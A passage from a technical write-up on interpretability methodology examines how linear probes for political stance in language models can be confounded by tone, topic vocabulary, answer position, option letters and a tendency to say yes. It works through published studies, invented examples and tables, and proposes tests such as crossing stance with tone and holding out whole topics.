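| Feminist movement | 39.1 | 61.7 | 57.5 |
| Hillary Clinton | 36.8 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| Legalization of abortion | 40.3 | 41.3 | 66.4 |

For three of the targets, tone alone did slightly better than the classifier. For abortion it was almost useless. (The climate scores are shaky, because only 6.5 percent of the test tweets opposed the statement.)

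Whether positive tone goes with support or opposition also differs between targets. In the atheism test set, 59 percent of tweets were positive but only 15 percent favoured atheism, so matching positive tone with support could not have scored above about 53. The 65.8 must come from matching positive tone with opposition, presumably because many opponents of atheism wrote warmly about God. By the same arithmetic, positive tone went with support for Clinton and for feminism. A probe that learned tone from tweets about Clinton would therefore tend to mistake opposition to atheism for support, and support for opposition.

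This makes pooled figures misleading. In *Stance Detection on Social Media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2020) find an association of only 0.12 between tone and stance in these tweets, on a scale from 0 to 1, and call the two orthogonal. But their figure pools targets for which tone and stance are related in opposite directions, so tone could still be a strong confound on individual issues. Their earlier finding is a better reason not to assume that supporters sound positive. In *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2019) report that over 56 percent of supportive tweets in the same data used negative language, compared with about 61 percent of all the tweets. In a second dataset, which covered immigration and three other topics, 54 percent of supportive tweets did.

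Tone and stance differ partly because people often take a side by talking about something else. "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" praises Bush and implies opposition to Donald Trump. In Sobhani, Mohammad and Kiritchenko (2016), *Detecting Stance in Tweets And Analyzing its Interaction with Sentiment*, a stance classifier scored 75.3 on tweets that expressed an opinion about the target itself and 44.2 on tweets about something else. A tone classifier did about equally well on both (79.6 and 77.8). Adding features from lists of emotional words raised the tone score from 73.3 to 78.9 but lowered the stance score from 69.0 to 66.8.

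Tone and stance may overlap more in statements written for a probe than in tweets. A person or model asked to "argue against" a proposal may well use harsher words. Dataset builders should therefore have the tone of both sides rated before training anything on the data.

### A direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are tiny by current standards, represent tone strongly, so it could be more than a minor problem for a probe. They filled in short film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was …" with positive or negative words and fitted a sentiment direction in five ways: difference of means, logistic regression, the first principal component, k-means clustering and distributed alignment search. K-means splits the activations into two groups without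 labels. Distributed alignment search looks for the direction that most changes the model's output when the researcher swaps its value between two texts.

In the first layer of GPT2-small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five methods used the same adjectives and would have shared any confound in them. The causal tests are more convincing. Tigges and colleagues paired positive texts with negative ones and swapped only the part of the activation along the direction. The table shows how often this reversed Pythia-1.4B's prediction at each method's best layer.

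| Direction | Invented reviews | Phrases from real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Removing the direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B reduced accuracy from 100 to 62 percent on real reviews that the model had classified correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

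Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered performance by 18 points, even though a comma has no tone of its own. The model seems to gather the tone of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. This is a problem for opinion probes, which usually read the last token of a statement, often a full stop.

The direction is also not a simple count of happy and sad words. Tigges and colleagues compared the first and tenth layers of GPT2-small on 27 negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", and found that the value along the k-means direction changed sign between them in 96 percent of cases. The measured tone of "Cannabis should not be banned" may therefore depend on the layer, and equal numbers of positive and negative words on each side won't guarantee equal tone in the activations.

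It is less clear whether there is only one sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction they found might split into more specific ones, or might only be the main axis shared by several directions.

### Why the difference of means picks it up

In the invented rent-cap example, polarity was three times as strong as stance, and it dominated the difference of means unless more than 44 percent of the statements on each side were mismatched. The same holds for valence if it is equally strong. If 56 of 100 pro statements and 44 of 100 con statements are positive in tone, the probe already sorts mismatched items by tone. Someone reading the dataset could easily miss a gap that small.

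The factor of three is invented, but the example shows that when a direction is strong, even a slight imbalance in the data is enough to confound the probe. Because tone is a matter of degree, a few horrifying con statements can shift the class average as much as many mildly negative ones.

Combining issues can reduce the tone confound or make it worse. If supporters sound cheerful on half the issues and grim on the other half, the tone differences can cancel in the average, even though each issue still has the confound.

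### The valence flip test

A signal that appears to follow tone might only follow the topic. For example, a model could react to any mention of a PhD application as emotional, whatever the outcome. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tests for this with 100 sets of three prompts. In one set, the user is accepted into a dream PhD program, is rejected from it, or receives an email about it. The email prompt is neutral and serves as the baseline for both the good and the bad news.

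The test scores the model's probabilities for the next word:

score = average log p(positive words) − average log p(negative words)

The positive words include "congratulations" and "wonderful". The gap for each piece of news is its score minus the neutral prompt's score. A flip occurs when the gap is above zero for the good news and below zero for the bad news.

| Model | Good news raises score | Bad news lowers score | Flip (both) | Product of the first two |
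|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 69% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

Venkatesh compares the flip rates with a chance level of 50 percent, which is too high. Two unrelated coin tosses would produce a flip 25 percent of the time, and a model that reacted only to the topic would almost never flip, because it would shift the same way for both kinds of news. The results are therefore further above chance than Venkatesh claims. But the last column, which is not in the paper, shows that the flip rates are almost exactly what we'd expect if failures on good and bad news were unrelated, so combining the two conditions adds little to the separate rates.

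The test rules out topic as an explanation but not individual words, since a model that recognised only "accepted" and "rejected" would pass on the PhD prompts. A few items are harder to pass by recognising single words, such as the bad news that a biopsy "came back positive". The list of negative words oddly includes "okay", "noted" and "fine", which are flat rather than negative. However, the average gaps kept their signs with two other lists, which included "unfortunately" and "failed".

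Venkatesh also copied activations from the emotional prompts into the neutral one, layer by layer. The effect of bad news typically peaked 14 to 27 percent of the way through the network, and the effect of good news peaked at 53 to 66 percent. If the same pattern holds for arguments, the layer a researcher picks could determine whether a probe is more sensitive to grim texts or to cheerful ones.

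The flip test measures the model's output, but it is easy to adapt to an opinion probe by using the probe's score instead. The tester starts with a neutral sentence, such as "The council discussed the rent cap", and writes a pro and a con statement in the same tone. A stance probe should score the pro statement above this baseline and the con statement below it. The tester then keeps the stance fixed and writes one cheerful and one grim version. Between these two versions, a stance probe should hardly ever flip, while a tone probe should flip most of the time.

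### What else a sentiment probe picks up

Even a probe trained to detect sentiment may respond to other things. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of Gemma-2-2B's computation contribute to the score of a probe trained on film reviews. They replaced some of the model's internal calculations with a large set of sparse features, only a few of which are active on any text, and followed the features' influence on the score.

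The most informative feature for the sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative texts. Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the kind of text rather than its sentiment. Another feature responded to positive superlatives, even when they were part of proper names. A third responded to expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion, and was more active on negative texts, though not only on them.

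A feature that is equally active on both classes can't separate them, but it can shift the score of every review. The probe's threshold may then be wrong on other kinds of text, where the feature is absent. The probe may still read sentiment. Palit and colleagues say that their list of features only partly recovers the probe's direction, and their method can miss or merge features. Their result does show that a "valence direction" from film reviews may contain more than valence, which matters if we compare an opinion probe with it.

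### Valence and choice

A probe can also detect something that has little effect on what the model does next. When Palit and colleagues removed the features that mattered only to a toxicity probe, the probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's next word never changed. There is now good evidence, however, that models do use valence.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a valence direction from 224 passages about states such as contentment and 224 about states such as dread. They took the difference between the two sets' means and removed the ten main axes along which neutral passages vary. Each model first wrote, without steering, about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had the model process the same text again, adding the valence direction only during the passages about one zone.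 Finally, they switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in.

The words were identical in every condition, so only the model's stored computations could affect the choice. The effect was robust in five of seven open-weight models. In these models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the zone, negative steering made it less likely, and stronger steering had a larger effect. The effect reversed when the model was asked which zone to avoid. Steering along directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow had smaller effects.

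Steering also worked about as well when the passages described visits by someone called Maya, so the model seems to treat valence as a property of the place rather than as a feeling of its own. If it does the same with policies, a grim passage about a tax could make the model favour the tax less. The steering effect was small in the base version of OLMo-2-32B and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses judgements of which of two responses is better. The valence direction hardly changed between stages, so training seems to have connected an existing representation of tone to the model's choices.

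The experiment makes it plausible that positive valence and approval are connected inside the model, and not only in badly built datasets. However, choosing between two invented zones is very different from favouring a rent cap.

### Testing an opinion probe for tone

The most direct test is to run the probe on pro and con statements written in a neutral tone, such as "The council should adopt the rent cap" and "The council should reject the rent cap". If the probe does well on emotional arguments but close to chance on these, it was probably relying on tone. Human raters should check that the statements are neutral, because "reject" may sound more negative than "adopt". A smaller drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, since neutral statements may also express weaker support or opposition.

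The next test is to score emotional texts that take no side. A probe for stance on rent caps should not rank "My sister's baby was born healthy this morning" above "My sister's dog died this morning". Venkatesh's accepted-and-rejected prompts would work, as would Berg and Kaiser's mood passages. Film reviews are a poor choice because they take a side, for or against the film. The average score difference between happy and sad texts is best reported as a fraction of the difference between pro and con texts.

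Crossing stance with tone puts both on one scale. The scores here are invented:

| | Cheerful | Grim |
|---|---|---|
| For the sugar tax | "A sugar tax would give our children healthy smiles." +5 | "Sugar is rotting children's teeth, and only a tax will stop it." −1 |
| Against the sugar tax | "Families are cutting sugar brilliantly without a tax." +1 | "A sugar tax would be a cruel blow to poor families." −5 |

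Changing the stance within a column moves the score by 4, and changing the tone within a row moves it by 6, so this probe responds more to tone than to stance.

### What the angle can and can't show

Another check needs no new pro or con texts. Fit a valence direction v on emotional texts without a stance, and compare it with the probe's direction w:

cos θ = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

A cosine of 0 means the directions are perpendicular. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines with a magnitude of about 0.016, but directions for real concepts are a fairer comparison. Berg and Kaiser's three non-emotional directions had cosines of at most 0.07 with their valence direction.

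No cosine is low enough to guarantee that a probe is safe. In the invented example, where valence is three times as strong as stance, tone contributes as much to the score as stance at a cosine of only 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. If valence were ten times as strong, this would happen at a cosine of 0.10. Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine should be a better guide than the ordinary one. A cosine near 0 can also mislead if the model has several valence directions and the researcher has fitted only one.

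A clearly non-zero cosine, on the other hand, doesn't prove that tone leaked in from the training data. Suppose the model's own stance direction is

S = U + b·V

where U is perpendicular to the valence direction V, and b is positive because the model represents approval partly as something good. A difference-of-means probe trained on perfectly balanced data would find S, and its cosine with V would still be above 0. It would also give happy texts without a stance higher scores than sad ones, so that test can't separate the two explanations either. Erasing V from the activations would stop the probe from responding to tone along that direction, but would also discard part of how the model represents approval.

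Refitting the probe on data with equal tone on both sides is more informative. If the cosine drops from 0.5 to 0.1, most of the overlap came from the original dataset. If it barely changes, the model itself may associate approval with positive tone, or the human raters may have missed differences in tone that the model detects.

A further test is to fit one stance direction on proposals to ban something harmful and another on proposals to introduce something pleasant, then compare each with V. Supporters of a ban on torture have reason to write about terrible things, while supporters of a new public holiday have reason to write about pleasant ones. If approval of a proposal itself has a positive valence in the model, both directions should lean towards V. If the probe is picking up the tone of the arguments, the direction for bans should lean away from V.

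## Is the probe reading the subject under discussion?

When both members of every contrast pair discuss the same proposal, subtraction cancels the topic. Topic can still affect the probe if some pairs lose a member or the labels are uneven across issues, because the pro and con averages then cover different mixes of subjects. It can also affect the probe when supporters and opponents of a proposal use different words, since subtraction doesn't remove those differences.

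### Uneven labels

*Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (Reuver, Verberne and colleagues, 2021) uses 25,492 sentences on eight issues. Annotators had labelled each sentence as pro, con or no argument. The table gives the training counts for four issues. The last column, calculated from the counts, is each issue's share of all pro sentences minus its share of all con sentences.

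| Issue | Pro | Con | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 316 | 789 | −8.8 points |
| Gun control | 566 | 479 | +5.2 points |
| Minimum wage | 414 | 396 | +2.8 points |
| Abortion | 490 | 591 | +0.5 points |

A difference-of-means probe trained on these sentences picks up each issue's topic in proportion to that last column:

w = S + δ₁·T₁ + δ₂·T₂ + …

Here S is the stance direction, T₁ is the topic vector of the first issue and δ₁ is its difference in share. Suppose the topic vectors are perpendicular and three times as strong as stance, like polarity in the rent-cap example. A statement about the death penalty then gets 9 × (−0.088), or about −0.8, from its topic. A pro statement gets only +0.5 from its stance. Its total is therefore −0.3, and the probe labels it as opposing the death penalty.

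This problem would barely show in overall accuracy. Always guessing the more common stance on each issue would be right for 57.0 percent of the pro and con sentences, and always guessing con would be right for 55.6 percent. Knowing the topic therefore adds only 1.4 percentage points across the whole collection, but topic could still ruin the probe on one issue.

In data written for a probe, the same thing happens if the model generating the statements refuses to argue one side of an issue, or if a quality filter removes more statements from that side. This is easy to fix by discarding statements that have lost their partner, or by computing the difference of means within each issue and averaging the results, which removes the topic vectors from w.

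### Each issue has its own words

Equal counts don't help if the two sides use different vocabulary. Reuver and colleagues trained a word-based classifier on the abortion sentences alone. Its best clues for the pro side included "reproductive", "mother" and "healthy", and those for the con side included "babies", "life" and "conception". None of these words was among the top clues for separating pro from con across all eight issues. Many of the top clues across issues look accidental, such as "pronounced" for pro and "workshop" for con.

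The same word or argument can also signal support on one issue and opposition on another. The first three rows here are invented, and the last comes from sentences that Reuver and colleagues' classifiers got wrong.

| Word or argument | On one issue | On another |
|---|---|---|
| "choice" | For legal abortion | Against school uniforms |
| "life" | Against legal abortion | For a ban on assault weapons |
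| "border" | For a border wall | Against resettling refugees |
| Innocent people will die | For gun control | Against abortion |

A probe can do well by learning a separate list of words for each issue. The lists may even include names, since a partisan direction also encodes who says what, as Tam notes. To see how this works, leave out the topic part and write the activation of a statement on issue t as

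a = s·(S + D_t)

where s is +1/2 for pro and −1/2 for con, and D_t is the difference in vocabulary between the two sides of that issue. Training on equal numbers of pairs from K issues gives

w = S + (D₁ + … + D_K)/K

If all these vectors are perpendicular, the average pro score minus the average con score is

|S|² + |D_t|²/K on an issue from the training data

|S|² on a new issue

Suppose S is zero, so the model has no stance direction common to all issues. The probe still separates pro from con on every issue it was trained on, but it fails completely on a new one.

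Real vocabularies overlap, which adds the average of D_new · D_t to the gap on a new issue. This average is positive if the new issue's supporters talk like supporters in the training data. It is negative if the new issue's opponents talk like them instead, and the probe may then score below chance.

### Holding out a whole topic

A random split puts statements on the same issue in both the training and the test data, so it measures the larger of the two gaps. It may even split a pair between the two sets. A held-out topic test measures the gap on a new issue by training the probe on all issues but one, testing it on that one, and repeating until every issue has been held out.

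Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, ran both kinds of test on the same eight-issue collection. Their linear probes classified sentences as pro, con or neutral, and the scores are F1 averaged over the three classes.

| Model | Mixed topics | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (fixed word vectors, no context) | 41.6 | 34.1 |
| BART (121 million parameters) | 60.8 | 44.4 |
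| Llama-2 13B | 66.8 | 44.2 |
| Pythia 12B | 65.2 | 41.6 |
| Pythia 12B, trained without duplicate texts | 66.1 | 50.4 |

Llama-2 is about a hundred times the size of BART and scores 6 points higher on the random split, which mixes topics, but no higher on held-out topics. Someone who ran only the random split would conclude that the larger model represents stance better.

A held-out score of 44 is compatible with no ability to tell pro from con on a new issue. Always answering "neutral" would score only about 24, but a probe that recognised every neutral sentence and called everything else con would score about 57. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but a fair test would leave out the neutral sentences.

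An average over held-out topics can hide bad failures. Reuver and colleagues retrained the small language model BERT, a more flexible method than a linear probe, on seven issues at a time and tested it on held-out issues. Its F1 averaged 61.7 but ranged from 53.0 on gun control to 69.3 on cloning. On abortion, it labelled 44 percent of pro sentences as con and only 33 percent as pro. It makes sense to report the score for each issue, or at least the lowest one.

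The gap between training and held-out accuracy is especially large in very small datasets. Frank (2026) reports in *How Alignment Routes* that probes for politically sensitive text can reach 100 percent accuracy, but so can probes trained on arbitrary labels. With a whole category held out, the probes for politically sensitive text stayed at 91 to 100 percent, while those trained on arbitrary labels fell to chance.

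A companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), used 48 prompts, half on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and half matched controls. The probe's 100 percent accuracy was measured on the prompts it was trained on. With 48 activations of 4,096 entries each, a linear probe can reproduce almost any labelling, and one trained to separate food from technology also reached 100 percent.

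Frank then trained on five of six sensitive categories, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and tested on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8 to 100 percent across eight models. Frank picked that layer after seeing the results, which mattered for some models. GLM-4-9B scored 94.8 percent at its best layer but averaged 78.8 percent over a range of layers chosen in advance. The test sets were also tiny. (Frank gives their sizes as 2 to 8 prompts, but these add up to only 24. Scores such as 94 percent, or 15 out of 16, suggest they were twice as large.)

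The arbitrary probes also fell to about 50 percent on ordinary random folds, so their failure is little evidence that holding out a category is a useful test. The real probes' success is more informative, but it isn't evidence about stance. Political sensitivity is nearly a topic itself, and the sensitive categories all involve the Chinese government. A probe that detected references to that government could pass whichever of these categories was held out.

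Opinion datasets can have the same problem. Holding out abortion is a weak test if the training data includes contraception, because the two debates share much of their vocabulary. Holding out related issues as a group is safer.

### Seventeen topics on four axes

Hu and colleagues make the most ambitious attempt to handle differences between issues. They argue that a single left-right axis mixes ideas that should be kept separate, and replace it with four axes.

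| Dimension | Left | Right | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Economy and jobs, taxes, banking and finance |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | World, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ |

GPT-4o wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning comment on each of 970 headlines from AllSides, a website that compares news coverage across the political spectrum. The prompts contained terms adapted from 8values, an online political quiz, such as "progressive tax" and "wealth redistribution" for economic equality.

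Hu and colleagues used three methods to fit directions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On test statements from the same dataset, logistic regression averaged 92 to 96 percent accuracy across the four dimensions, depending on the model. The difference of means averaged 64 to 92 percent, and the first principal component of the pair differences averaged 50 to 84 percent. These figures use the best layer for each dimension.

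Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single axis by plotting activations from layer 20 of Llama3-8B in two dimensions. Right-leaning "market" statements were mixed in with left-leaning "liberty" ones, which is unsurprising because both tend to argue for less state control. The principal-component directions for "equality" (left) and "authority" (right) had a cosine of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. They interpret this drop as the two concepts becoming disentangled.

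The prompts suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the early overlap. The word "regulation" is on the lists for both equality and authority. If GPT-4o used it in both sets of statements, the shared word could make directions fitted at an early layer similar.

Hu and colleagues then tested their logistic-regression probes on the 8values questionnaire and on material from an AllSides bias-rating exercise. They report that the four-dimensional probes stayed accurate while a probe trained on a single left-right axis got worse, although it had also done well on the original test set. This is better evidence than a random split because the wording and format are new. But the original dataset took its political terms from 8values and its headlines from AllSides, so the new material probably shares its subjects and some of its vocabulary. They do not describe a test that leaves one of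 the 17 topics out of training.

Splitting the axis seems to both remove a topic confound and build topic into the labels. A probe for economics no longer has to treat "regulation" as left-wing in one statement and right-wing in another. But it now needs to work on only three closely related topics, and recognising "redistribution" and "deregulation" may be enough. Low cosines between the four dimensions don't rule this out, because four lists of subject-specific words would produce them too.

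Hu and colleagues also tested each dimension's probe on unseen statements from all four dimensions, and the result points to something shared across them. If a probe trained only on economics can sort statements about religion, it has learned more than economic vocabulary. But then it is puzzling that a single axis trained on all the data did worse. Leaving out one topic at a time, and then one whole dimension at a time, would help to explain this.

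### Why a probe fails on a new topic

A probe may fail on a held-out topic for two main reasons. It may have learned the vocabulary of the training issues even though the model has a general stance direction, or the model may have no single pro-con direction across issues.

Some evidence suggests that a model's political leaning is shared across issues. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained left- and right-leaning versions of four models on each of six topics. They looked for neurons (single units inside a layer) whose activity differed between the two versions. About 4.35 percent of neurons differed for all six topics, and about 0.65 percent were specific to one topic. When they copied the activity of the neurons that differed for all six topics from a right-leaning version into the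 original model, its answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the activity of topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on their own topic.

But that experiment concerns the slant of text a model writes, while an opinion probe usually detects the stance of text the model reads. Left and right also differ from pro and con. In the United States, support for legal abortion is usually left-wing, and support for the death penalty is usually right-wing.

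Before choosing between the two explanations, a researcher should rule out a wrong threshold by computing AUROC within the held-out issue, because shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change AUROC. If the AUROC is also poor, the next step is to fit a new probe on part of that issue's data and test it on the rest. If this probe fails too, stance may not be linearly readable at that layer for that issue, and the original failure provides little evidence about whether issues share a direction.

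If the new probe works, training on more issues may help. Some of Ying and colleagues' truth probes transferred badly, and joint training fixed this. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for probes that distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, and joint training raised these to 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

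Joint training can't settle the question if the test issue is also in the training set, because a sum of unrelated vocabulary directions would also pass the test. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general truth directions may be combinations of narrower ones. They also found narrower directions. After they removed the general directions from the activations, probes could still detect truth within one domain but were near chance on the others.

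The better test is to train on 2, 4, 8 and then 16 issues, always testing on issues left out of training. The held-out AUROC should rise if the model has a shared stance direction, because the vocabulary specific to each issue should average out, and stay near 0.5 if it has none. Related issues must be kept on the same side of the train/test split, or the AUROC may rise only because the larger training set includes a debate similar to one in the test set.

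Another approach is to break the link between words and stance within each issue. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) measured how much this can help, using probes for whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the food and the service agreed 90 percent of the time. Rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service, among the Qwen2.5-7B probes statistically tied for the best accuracy. When the two opinions were unrelated in training, the shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2 and 28 percent. Klein attributes part of the remaining shift to overlap between the model's own directions for food and service.

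For abortion, this would mean adding pro statements that mention babies and con statements that mention mothers, and doing the same for the other training issues. If performance on held-out issues then improves, the problem was with the original probe. If neither this nor adding more issues helps, it is more likely that the model has no general pro and con direction, at least at that layer.

The model may instead organise issues by political camp. A pro and con probe trained on equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing proposals would then cancel out the difference between the camps and fail on new issues. Relabelling the same statements as left or right and repeating the held-out test would reveal this. But a left-right axis may also miss some differences in opinion. In survey data from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people's positions varied almost as much along a second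 axis as along the liberal-conservative one, though each person answered only four issue questions.

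## Is the probe reading where the answer sits, or which letter or word it is?

Polarity, valence and topic are features of a statement. Other confounds appear when a researcher asks the model a question and records an activation as it answers. The answer may be a letter ("A" or "B"), "yes" or "no", or a point on a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". If the pro answer is always listed first, or is always "A" or "yes", a probe can learn that position, letter or word instead of the stance.

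An option's position, letter and wording are separate features. Serial position is its place in the list, the option letter is the symbol in front of it, and the answer word is its text, such as "yes" or "favour".

### One question in four arrangements

There are four ways to print the options for "Do you favour or oppose a later start to the school day?"

| Arrangement | Options as printed | Place of "Favour" | Letter of "Favour" | Probe score for the answer "Favour" |
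|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A) Favour, (B) Oppose | first | A | +5 |
| 2 | (A) Oppose, (B) Favour | second | B | −3 |
| 3 | (B) Favour, (A) Oppose | first | B | −1 |
| 4 | (B) Oppose, (A) Favour | second | A | +3 |

The scores are invented and follow the formula

score = s + p + 3l

where s is +1 for a pro answer and −1 for a con answer, p is +1 if the chosen option comes first and −1 if it comes second, and l is +1 for the letter A and −1 for B.

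Researchers who swap the options usually go from arrangement 1 to arrangement 2, which changes both the place and the letter of "Favour". The score drops by 8, so the probe clearly responds to the format, but the drop would be the same if place had a weight of 3 and letter a weight of 1. The other two arrangements separate the two effects. Changing only the letter (1 to 3) lowers the score by 6, and changing only the place (1 to 4) lowers it by 2.

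The ordinary swap is still useful because averaging the scores from arrangements 1 and 2 gives +1, the contribution of stance alone. Each format effect cancels across the two arrangements, provided the effects are additive. But a swap can miss large format effects that offset each other. If place had a weight of 3 and letter a weight of −3, swapping would not change the score.

None of the four arrangements separates opinion from the answer word, since "favour" is the pro answer in all of them. Separating them requires reverse-worded items, such as a question about keeping the present start time, where "favour" is the anti answer.

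### How models respond when the options move

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this design on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They asked each question in its original form and again with the letters reversed, the order reversed or both, and counted how often the model switched to a different option. The models are old, but the results show why all four arrangements matter. These are the percentages of changed answers for three Llama 2 chat models on Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options per question.

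| Model | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Both (the ordinary swap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| 13B | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| 70B | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |

The 7B model chose almost entirely by position, and the two larger models chose mostly by letter. The ordinary swap gives nearly the same result for all three. Their accuracy was between 44 and 49 percent, about what guessing would give, so they seem to have relied on position or letter when they didn't know the answer.

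Three stronger models of the time, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, were more sensitive to the order of the options than to their letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. They also changed their answers more often on subjects where they were less accurate. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a model may handle them more like hard questions than easy ones, unless training has given it a firm answer on the issue.

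Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every place. They show that

unevenness = flip rate × positional skew

Unevenness is the standard deviation, across letters, of each letter's share of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. Positional skew is the same standard deviation computed only over the questions that flip. Questions with a stable answer contribute no unevenness, because the chosen option appears under each letter equally often.

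For example, suppose a model flips on 40 percent of two-option questions and answers A three quarters of the time on those questions. It then answers A 60 percent of the time overall, an unevenness of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. A model that flips on only 20 percent of questions, but always answers A on them, has the same unevenness (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10).

The difference matters to anyone who labels training items with the model's own answers. On a two-option question, a flip means the model gave the same letter in both orders, so the label depends on which order the researcher used. This would affect 40 percent of the first model's labels and 20 percent of the second's.

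Ok and colleagues find that more accurate models flip less (a rank correlation of −0.95) and that flips occur mostly on questions where the two leading options have similar probabilities. Because each letter stays in the same place, their results can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter. Combining each order with its reversal removed about a third of the flips, but partly by making the model settle on the same wrong option. Opinion questions have no answer key that would reveal this, so a stable answer doesn't prove that the model holds a view.

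Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, reports large letter effects on real survey questions. Kang gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct pairs of questions from Gallup, Pew and other surveys, assigning "A" and "B" to the answers both ways round. The main measure is the probability that the model gives the two questions different answers when they are asked in one order, minus the same probability for the other order. This difference is close to zero in human surveys.

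Kang compared the two letter assignments on 13 pairs, three of them controls with the names changed. For one pair, the measure was −0.56 under one assignment and +0.92 under the other. In 8 of the 13, this measure or a related measure of order effects shifted by more than 0.3. In 4, switching the letters changed the verdict on whether the model matched the human pattern.

The model was also nearly certain of most answers. In 17 of the 18 pairs tested, more than half of the readings gave one answer a probability above 99 percent. Averaging over the letter assignments can therefore make the model look unsure when it isn't. A model that picks A with 99 percent probability under both assignments has an average support of 50 percent, the same as an undecided model, so it is better to report each assignment separately.

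Position isn't always the main problem, though. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write an argument for a given point on a five-point scale and then identify that point from the text. GPT-4o-mini recovered "agree strongly" 93 percent of the time but "agree" only 11 percent. Repeating the identification with shuffled options and averaging the results did not help much. One of the most common errors across models was to turn a moderate stance into an extreme one, which has more to do with the strength of the stance than with the position of the option.

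### Do models tend to say yes?

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which researchers call acquiescence. If models do the same and "yes" is always the pro answer, a probe trained on their answers may detect a tendency to say yes rather than support for the pro side.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on nine legal-text tasks. Questions had a neutral version ("Valid" or "Void"?) and versions that asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the clause was valid. In English, changing the neutral question to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option, "void", by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

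The published counts don't support that conclusion. For the "disagree" questions, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of neutral answers for the second option. But answering "no" to whether you disagree that a clause is valid means choosing the first option, so the comparison should be with neutral answers for the first option. By that comparison, all five models answered "no" less often than they should have.

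A fairer test is to add up the "yes" answers to the two opposite questions. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of them for each item, so the total should be 3,394, the number of English items.

| Model | "Yes, I agree" | "Yes, I disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
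| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

Four of the five models said "yes" 20 to 30 percent too often, and GPT-4o was almost exactly balanced. So most of these models seem to lean towards "yes", as people do. Overlooking the "dis" in "disagree" could explain the excess for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, which said "yes" to most of the "agree" questions, but not for Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B, which said "no" to most of those questions.

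Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish and used only one wording per condition. Braun also tested a legal question, whether a clause is void, rather than a political opinion, so the size of the effect could be quite different on a question about rents or abortion.

### How the letter gets into the activation

Just before it answers, the model converts the activation of the last token into a score for every possible next token. For the two letters, this means that

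log p(A) − log p(B) = (u_A − u_B) · a

where a is the final activation after a last rescaling, and u_A and u_B are the model's output weights for the two letters. The right-hand side is itself a linear probe. At the last layer, then, there is always a direction for the letter the model is about to produce. If "A" is always the pro answer, that direction gives every stance label correctly.

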